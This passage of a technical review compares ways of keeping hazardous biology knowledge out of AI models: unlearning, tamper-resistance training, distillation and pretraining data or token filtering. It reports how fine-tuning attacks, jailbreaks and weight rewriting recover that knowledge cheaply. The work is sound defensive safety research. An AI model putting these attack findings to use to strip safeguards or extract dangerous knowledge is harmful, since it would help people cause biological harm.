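| Gradient ascent with retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. So little text can hardly teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the models. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not fully caught up even after far longer fine-tuning.

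Unlearning methods differ in how they fail. In an experiment described in the online post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing one direction from each model's activations recovered 64 per cent of the lost performance for NPO, but produced no confirmed recovery for gradient ascent with a retain term or for one variant of NPO. This difference calls for caution, because in Che and colleagues' table fine-tuning restored the knowledge almost completely after gradient ascent.

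### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, is meant to make a model resist fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an opponent's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported that it was the first method to withstand the tests its developers considered. But Deeb and Roger note that the same paper found TAR vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

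In Che and colleagues' tests, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's WMDP-Bio score by more than ten points. But the model's MT-Bench score of 1.2 suggests it often struggled to write fluently, so this resistance isn't very useful.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, including TAR, against nine kinds of tampering. The study measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests, so its results bear on unlearning only indirectly. The researchers searched for the most effective settings for each attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully compliant and convincing harmful answer.

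TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but the model's MMLU-Pro score was about 18 per cent with TAR and 45 per cent without it. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. When the team itself applied TAR to three models, the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the other two.

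Defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. A tuned version of TAR lowered the harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.22 on one model. This attack is more like a customer slipping a few harmful examples into a hosted fine-tuning job, so TAR might be of some use to a provider that sells fine-tuning, though it offers much less to a developer who releases the weights.

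Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred. A developer's own test is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will withstand fine-tuning.

### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unlearning is so easy to undo. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one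 learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The difference must come from the old weights, which suggests replacing them. The developer first unlearns the unwanted subject with a method that needs little compute, then trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, a process called distillation. The fresh model copies only what the unlearned model does, so it doesn't pick up most of the knowledge hidden in the old weights. This approach also needs far less labelling than data filtering, which requires a developer to classify all of the pretraining text. The unlearning step here used labels for less than 0.01 per cent of that text.

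Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The copy is unchanged when α is 0, and little of the old model remains as α approaches 1. The constant β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α generally makes the knowledge harder to restore, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

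These figures come from small models made to unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division. On WMDP, distilling the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made the knowledge harder to restore, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88 per cent. Other methods designed to resist retraining offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger experiment.

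A developer who pays for 60 to 80 per cent of another training run loses most of the cost advantage of unlearning. The method makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because unlearning the large model first adds little cost. The original model would still contain the knowledge, and the developer would have to keep it secure or delete it.

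### Rebuilding a missing fact from its neighbours

Removing a fact may not be enough if the model can infer it from others, as in the example of who owns Brookfield Place. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues try to remove enough of the supporting facts to prevent this. For example, a model may no longer recall that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

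Their method searches for chains of facts that lead to the target. It prompts the model with questions about related people and also looks for names in its activations that don't appear in its answers. Another language model then checks which chains imply the target. Deleting every fact in these chains would do unnecessary damage, so the method calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain it has found with the lowest total confidence from the model. The developer then unlearns the target and the selected facts with an existing method such as gradient ascent or NPO.

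The team removed 100 facts about Harry Potter characters from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They scored the results from 0 (chains as strong as before) to 1 (chains completely broken). With NPO on Qwen, removing only the targets scored 0.79 and left 89 per cent of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Removing every supporting fact scored 0.97 but left 65 per cent unchanged, while the minimum cut scored 0.93 and left 78 per cent unchanged. On Gemma, removing every supporting fact with NPO broke all the chains but also reduced the scores for nearby facts and on a reasoning test to zero. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but scored only 0.70 for breaking the chains.

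The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. Its average score across five unlearning methods on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Dangerous virology involves far more than 200 facts, and the links between them are less regular than those in a family tree. Because the method relies on unlearning techniques that fine-tuning can reverse, someone with the weights could probably restore many of the facts it removes.

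### Where unlearning is still useful

Unlearning resists attacks much better when users can only send prompts. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the circuit-broken model's WMDP-Bio score only from 26 to 28 per cent, and RMU's from 26 to 34. Even a successful jailbreak would therefore yield mostly wrong answers. The provider can also apply unlearning to a finished model, for example when tests reveal a danger.

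The protection is still incomplete. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people used hand-written jailbreaks to extract hazardous information from an RMU model, even though the model had resisted many automated ones. In the comparison with Token Inoculation, RMU's wrong answers sometimes contained details someone could act on. A provider would therefore still want refusals and other checks in addition to unlearning.

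Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach. Testers can't easily tell how hard it is to reach, because they can't try every possible jailbreak, but Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks can help estimate this. In 64 of their 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Against private prompt attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute, this held for 60 of the 65. A provider can therefore fine-tune its own unlearned model and use the result as a cautious, though not certain, estimate of what jailbreaks could extract.

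## Filtering the training data so the knowledge is never learned

Unlearning is easy to undo because the knowledge is already in the weights when the developer tries to remove it. Data filtering removes the relevant text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. Developers of biological models already use this method. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

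Some language model developers also filter their training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI screened the training data for its open-weight model with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published about their filtering and found no precise account of what any of them removed or how well it worked. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and compared them.

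### A classifier and a threshold

A filter uses a classifier to score how likely each document is to cover the forget domain, and the developer removes every document that scores above a threshold. The filter will make some mistakes, either leaving a dangerous document in the training data (a false negative) or removing a harmless one (a false positive). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

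In a large corpus, even low error rates affect millions of documents. Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, and 4 million of them (1 per cent) are about dangerous virology. The figures below are invented, but a real filter could plausibly produce them.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 3.92 million (98%) | 3.2 million (80%) |
| Dangerous documents left in | 80,000 | 800,000 |
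| Harmless documents removed | 29.7 million (7.5%) | 0.4 million (0.1%) |
| Share of the whole corpus removed | 8.4% | 0.9% |

The low threshold leaves a tenth as many dangerous documents but removes 75 times as many harmless ones. Nearly nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless, because harmless documents are so much more common. At 1,200 tokens each, the 80,000 dangerous documents it misses still come to 96 million tokens, more than twice the amount of virology text that Roland and colleagues used to teach their models the subject.

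Whether removing too much text is worse than removing too little depends on how well the model can do without the harmless text that is lost. A model can learn general biology from the many documents that remain, so a developer with plenty of data can set a low threshold for removal. After their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is the more common problem.

### A filter for 410 million documents

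*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of filtering dangerous biology out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues released it in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built a two-stage filter so they wouldn't have to run a classifier on all 410 million documents in their main corpus.

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as relevant to their biology test, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, so a simple text search clears 91.58 per cent of the corpus.

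The second stage sends the remaining documents to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the risky subject from general biology. The threshold is 0.0105, so the filter removes a document even if the classifier gives it only about a 1 per cent chance of being about the risky subject. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed just 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. Building and running the full pipeline took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one of the models.

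The blocklist alone caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The harmless share is probably higher on the open web, where relevant documents are much rarer. The list includes "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so a filter based on it would remove many ordinary medical articles.

The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those used in annealing, a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents. The team replaced those with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier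 had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in annealing. The models differed only in their training text, so the team could attribute differences in their scores to the filter. The first two result columns show scores on the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing still scores 25 per cent.

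| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering brought their scores down to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, their scores stayed nine or ten points above that level, perhaps because they could still rule out some unlikely options. General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points without clearly removing more biology knowledge than the weak one, so removing the additional annealing documents seems to have helped little.

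To save computing time, the team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the full public WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open-weight model of similar size, scores 72 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a model from acquiring a moderate amount of biological knowledge, but it gives weaker evidence about models that would otherwise learn much more.

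### The fine-tuning attack

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Their attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while the longest attack in the ten earlier studies they compared had run for 3,000 steps. It was demanding because it used the papers from which WMDP's developers had written the exam questions.

The researchers ran the same attack on two versions of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking. One version also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training so that the safeguard can withstand interference. After a little fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models regained the unfiltered model's level of knowledge. The filtered models also improved, but after the full attack they still scored below the unfiltered model's starting score. The researchers call this tamper resistance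 rather than robustness because they expect that enough good text would eventually teach a filtered model the subject.

An attacker might instead try to collect the text that the filter removed. The team tested this with 80,000 of the removed documents scored highest by the classifier. The models learned less from these than from an equal number of tokens of the WMDP papers, although an attacker who had everything the filter removed might do better.

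Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt, but filtering held up better on average against an automated search for effective prompts. Models with both were the hardest to attack overall. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and circuit breaking partly prevents this.

The team also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with incorrect biology and mixed the results into the annealing data of filtered models. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and in some tests it raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better.

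Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.85 for harmful compliance and the unfiltered one 0.67. Fine-tuning removed the safeguards of both about equally well. A likely explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with virology, but can agree to a harmful request or write something abusive without any particular knowledge.

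### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and replaced it with other documents, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what counts as harmful, which had an F1 score of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. They also tried a two-step filter combining the small model with Claude, which should have been more accurate, but a model trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous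 questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone, and has to train at least a small model on the filtered data.

The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the "33 per cent" reduction the team reports. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code or prose, though results for mathematics varied with the threshold.

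By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage on multiple choice and 84 per cent of it when the model rated answers separately. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ. Chen and colleagues also started from a model that was barely better than guessing, so their test could not have detected a large loss of hazardous knowledge. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their result supports the claim that a filter can spare ordinary abilities, but gives little evidence on whether a filter could make a highly capable model safe.

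### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is crude because most documents cover more than one subject. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in the rest. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

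Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, and tried two ways of doing it. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them:

loss = − Σ m_t · log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and m_t is 0 if the classifier has labelled the token as medical and 1 otherwise. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model would not be trained to predict "inserted the catheter", but it would still see those words when predicting "before lunch" and may learn something about catheters from them. The other method, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder, but that leaves gaps in the text.

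Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which people can interpret, to find about 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activations. Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier that reads the text before and after each token. Its F1 score on web documents was 0.894.

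They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they varied the filtering threshold to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but about as well in other sciences and the humanities. The token-filtered models were right about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model when answering health questions in their own words. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Such a model would give an attacker little help, but it could easily mislead an ordinary user.

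An independent comparison found that token removal had a smaller advantage over document filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token removal. Rathi and Radford's results for their 1.8-billion-parameter models imply a nearly ninefold gap. Differences in model size and in the filters may each explain part of the discrepancy.

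Both of Glarou and Jaggi's figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used, which still did not restore the missing knowledge. The experiments had different targets, and learning to predict medical prose well is presumably easier than learning the specific facts on an exam.

Every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to some of the most medical of the removed documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, and the model's general performance hardly changed. However, the method makes false positives worse, because the model may train against harmless text as well as missing out on it.

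### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's slowdowns of more than 7,000 times for token removal and about 30 times for document filtering apply to their largest models. They estimated both figures from the regular way in which error falls as compute grows:

error ∝ compute^(−α)

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same error

The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. This is encouraging because the models that worry developers are far larger than the ones tested.

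The ratio can be converted into a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to parameter count, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model with a slowdown of 7,000 would therefore predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With a slowdown of 30, it would match an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating beyond the models they trained.

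Error falls slowly as compute grows, so a large compute ratio also doesn't mean an equally large gap in performance. If α were 0.05, a plausible value chosen here for illustration, using 7,000 times less compute would raise the error by only 56 per cent, and using 30 times less would raise it by 19 per cent. Neither figure measures whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure.

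The slowdown also does not cap what a filtered model can learn. As in Roland and colleagues' experiments, larger filtered models still did better on the removed subject than smaller ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and filtering again slows learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000. The effective compute on that subject is then about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, a little under half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models. Their unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test. The comparison is loose because the two experiments covered different subjects, but it suggests that a very large filtered model could still know a fair amount about the removed subject.

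If the slowdown keeps growing with model size, that model would know less than this estimate implies. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Mislabelled text and early decisions

All these results depend on labels, which contain mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from less text. This worked in their tests, but models trained on heavily filtered data did worse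 on everything.

A real classifier's errors are also less random than flipped labels, because it tends to miss whatever its training examples left out. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. The same facts might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in these forms to broaden the classifier's training set. Their main corpus was in English and their models handled only text, so the results don't show how well such a filter would work on other languages or on images. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems.

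Even a perfectly accurate classifier could miss text that contributes to dangerous abilities, because it selects text by subject rather than by what the text teaches. Casper and colleagues ask whether such abilities could emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter. The concern is greatest for software exploitation, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Even in virology, a filter broad enough to affect a very capable model would probably remove some biology that researchers and students need.

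The developer also has to choose the forget domain before training starts. If testing later reveals a danger nobody anticipated, filtering can't fix the finished model, and the developer must train a new one or rely on unlearning and refusals. Filtering only the later part of the training data is a poor compromise. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

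Finally, a filtered model has the same gaps in its knowledge for every user, including the vetted virology laboratory. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer could continue training a copy of the filtered model on the removed text and offer that copy only to trusted users, which would be cheaper than training a second model from scratch. But the developer would then have to protect a complete model from theft.

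## What it costs to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge

Anyone who downloads a filtered model can train it on the kind of text its developer left out. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the *Deep Ignorance* results, Stephen Casper, a lead author, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. However, one paper from October 2026 puts the computing cost of such training below $100, and another from the same month argues that some of the measured resistance to it came from how the weights happened to be written down.

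### The $50 run

Maiwald and colleagues base their $50 price for one fine-tuning run on a single sentence in *Deep Ignorance*. In it, O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are Nvidia chips built for AI. They made four runs, and it is unclear whether the 17 hours covered one run or all four. Maiwald and colleagues take it to mean all four, which gives 34 chip-hours. They estimate that a run that trains all of the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, and assume a price of $5 for each.

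A rough check supports their reading. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one run needs

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

Running at a realistic speed, about a third of its maximum, an H200 would finish in a little over 10 hours. If the 17 hours covered only one run, the price would still be only $170.

The $50 paid for only a partial recovery of the lost performance. The attack ended at 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models at that point as "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a full recovery would cost, although Maiwald and colleagues write that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance.

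A partial recovery may be enough for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and it is less than a thousandth of the model's training text. They also point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. The attacker can also put a relevant passage in the retrained model's prompt. When the team combined fine-tuning with passages that contained the answers, none of their defences held, including filtering together with circuit breaking.

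### Full recovery in protein models

Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing model weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). To find out what it takes to fully restore the missing knowledge, the institute's researchers worked with Maiwald and others to train ESM-2-type protein models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins). They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 per cent of the training sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9 per cent.

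Filtering mainly hurt performance on viral proteins, and the harm grew with model size. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, with a score of 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one no better than chance. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with the narrower filter. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

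Most of the damage in these averages came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models predicted best. In the influenza family, filtering lowered the largest model's ranking score by only 0.018. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so on this test a developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the narrower filter had removed. The table shows the cost of bringing a model trained with the widest filter up to the level of an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting viral sequences. The dollar figures assume, as the study does, that an H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34 per cent of its top speed.

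| Parameters | Operations needed (× 10^18) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovering the ability to rank mutations was cheaper, at roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. Performance also recovered sooner on the proteins that matter most for security. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on proteins from listed dangerous pathogens took less than half as much computation as on the slowest group, mainly proteins from viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on influenza proteins had already recovered by the first check.

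Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising amount of computation needed to teach the missing knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The last step in the table, from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, is weak evidence for this because the larger model needs about four times as much computation per token, which could account for the whole increase. The larger model learned the missing knowledge after between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens of training, and the smaller one after about 0.9 to 1 billion, so the larger one may not have needed any more text.

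Some of the lost ability also returned without any viral data. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33 per cent on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

The evidence from biological models already in use is harder to interpret. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) improved some dual-use abilities of Evo 2 by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had excluded. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded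 knowledge in some cases. It also reports that simple detectors could find dual-use signals in the models' internal activity, so the models may have had some useful information even before fine-tuning.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

The number of steps needed to retrain a model also depends on something that has nothing to do with knowledge. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, one after the other. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but they don't learn at the same speed. In one small step of ordinary training,

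change in a·b ≈ −(step size) × (a² + b²) × (slope of the loss)

The sum a² + b² is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the same step moves the second model's output 50 times as far. Large language models contain groups of weights that work in a similar way, so someone who has the weights can rewrite them to make the model learn faster or slower while behaving exactly as before.

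*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on another 100. The results are averages of three runs, and the last column gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% in training |
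|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights erased the unfiltered model's lead on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning reversed the order, so it appeared more resistant than a filtered model even though its developers had removed nothing. This isn't an easy defence for developers, because an attacker can rewrite the weights again.

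Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once we account for such rewriting, but their results do not establish this. A model can do well on questions it has just trained on by memorising the answers. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. That gap is uncertain, since it amounts to six questions out of 100 and scores varied by several points between runs. The experiment also lasted only 293 updates and used the simplest training rule, and they acknowledge that other rules need their own analysis. They didn't test a faster version of the unfiltered model, which might have restored its lead.

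Their mathematical argument does not depend on this experiment. They describe a model with one weight, a, that receives either +1 or −1 and should return the same number. If a is 0, the model always returns 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. But a single training step of the right size changes a to 1, and every answer is then correct. The model contained no information about the task, but it had almost nothing to learn because its structure already suited the task.

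A filtered language model is in a similar position insofar as its other knowledge prepares it for the missing subject. It may never have been trained on a virology paper, but it has learned English and a good deal of cell biology. How fast it learns virology depends on that preparation, on what the filter removed, and on how training changes its weights. Facts that it can't infer from other knowledge still have to be supplied, which may be why the gap on new questions was harder to close.

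### Suppressing the subject throughout pretraining

If a model's other training prepares it to learn the missing subject, a developer could try to make that preparation less useful. This is one way to understand DETER, a method from Glarou and Jaggi. It interrupts pretraining on filtered text with regular steps of gradient ascent on medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

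| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression on the largest model. Timing also mattered, since the attacker needed only 0.15 million tokens when Glarou and Jaggi instead applied the unlearning method RMU to the largest filtered model after pretraining.

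Suppression increases error in biology, the subject closest to medicine. Compared with the unfiltered model, the largest model's error on biology questions rose by 0.44 with filtering alone, by 0.59 with suppression added, and by 1.01 when individual medical tokens were filtered. In the smallest model, suppression was the worst of the three for biology, so this comparison may depend on scale. Starting suppression later in pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model somewhat harder to retrain but increased its error in biology from 0.70 to 1.02.

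The absolute amounts behind the ratio of 20 are tiny. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions about chips and prices, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take less than a minute on one H100 and cost about four cents. Nobody has tested whether the same ratio applies to the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance*, but if it did, that attack would cost $1,000.

### Why the estimates differ so much

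The token counts from these experiments differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

| Experiment | Test of recovery | Training text | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone, 1.03 billion parameters | Predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens | less than 1 cent |
| The same with suppression | The same | 2.09 million tokens | about 4 cents |
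| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Predicts viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | $47–79 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Matches an unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio | not reached after 305 million tokens | more than about $50 |

Much of the difference comes from what each team measured, since a small sample can teach a model the style of medical papers but not the particular facts needed to answer WMDP-Bio questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's own results, for example, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after about eight times as much fine-tuning as it had needed to pass their test on medical papers.

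The difficulty also depends on the subject. Medical prose is mostly ordinary English, which a filtered model has already learned, whereas each family of viral proteins has its own patterns. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and hardly changed on the rest. An attacker who wants to restore the model's ability across all the removed families therefore needs sequences from many of them.

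Every team also defined recovery as matching its own unfiltered model, and some of those models were weak. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest one on only about 20 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored far below Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP-Bio, so even if their filtered model had fully recovered, it would still have scored well below a model people can already download.

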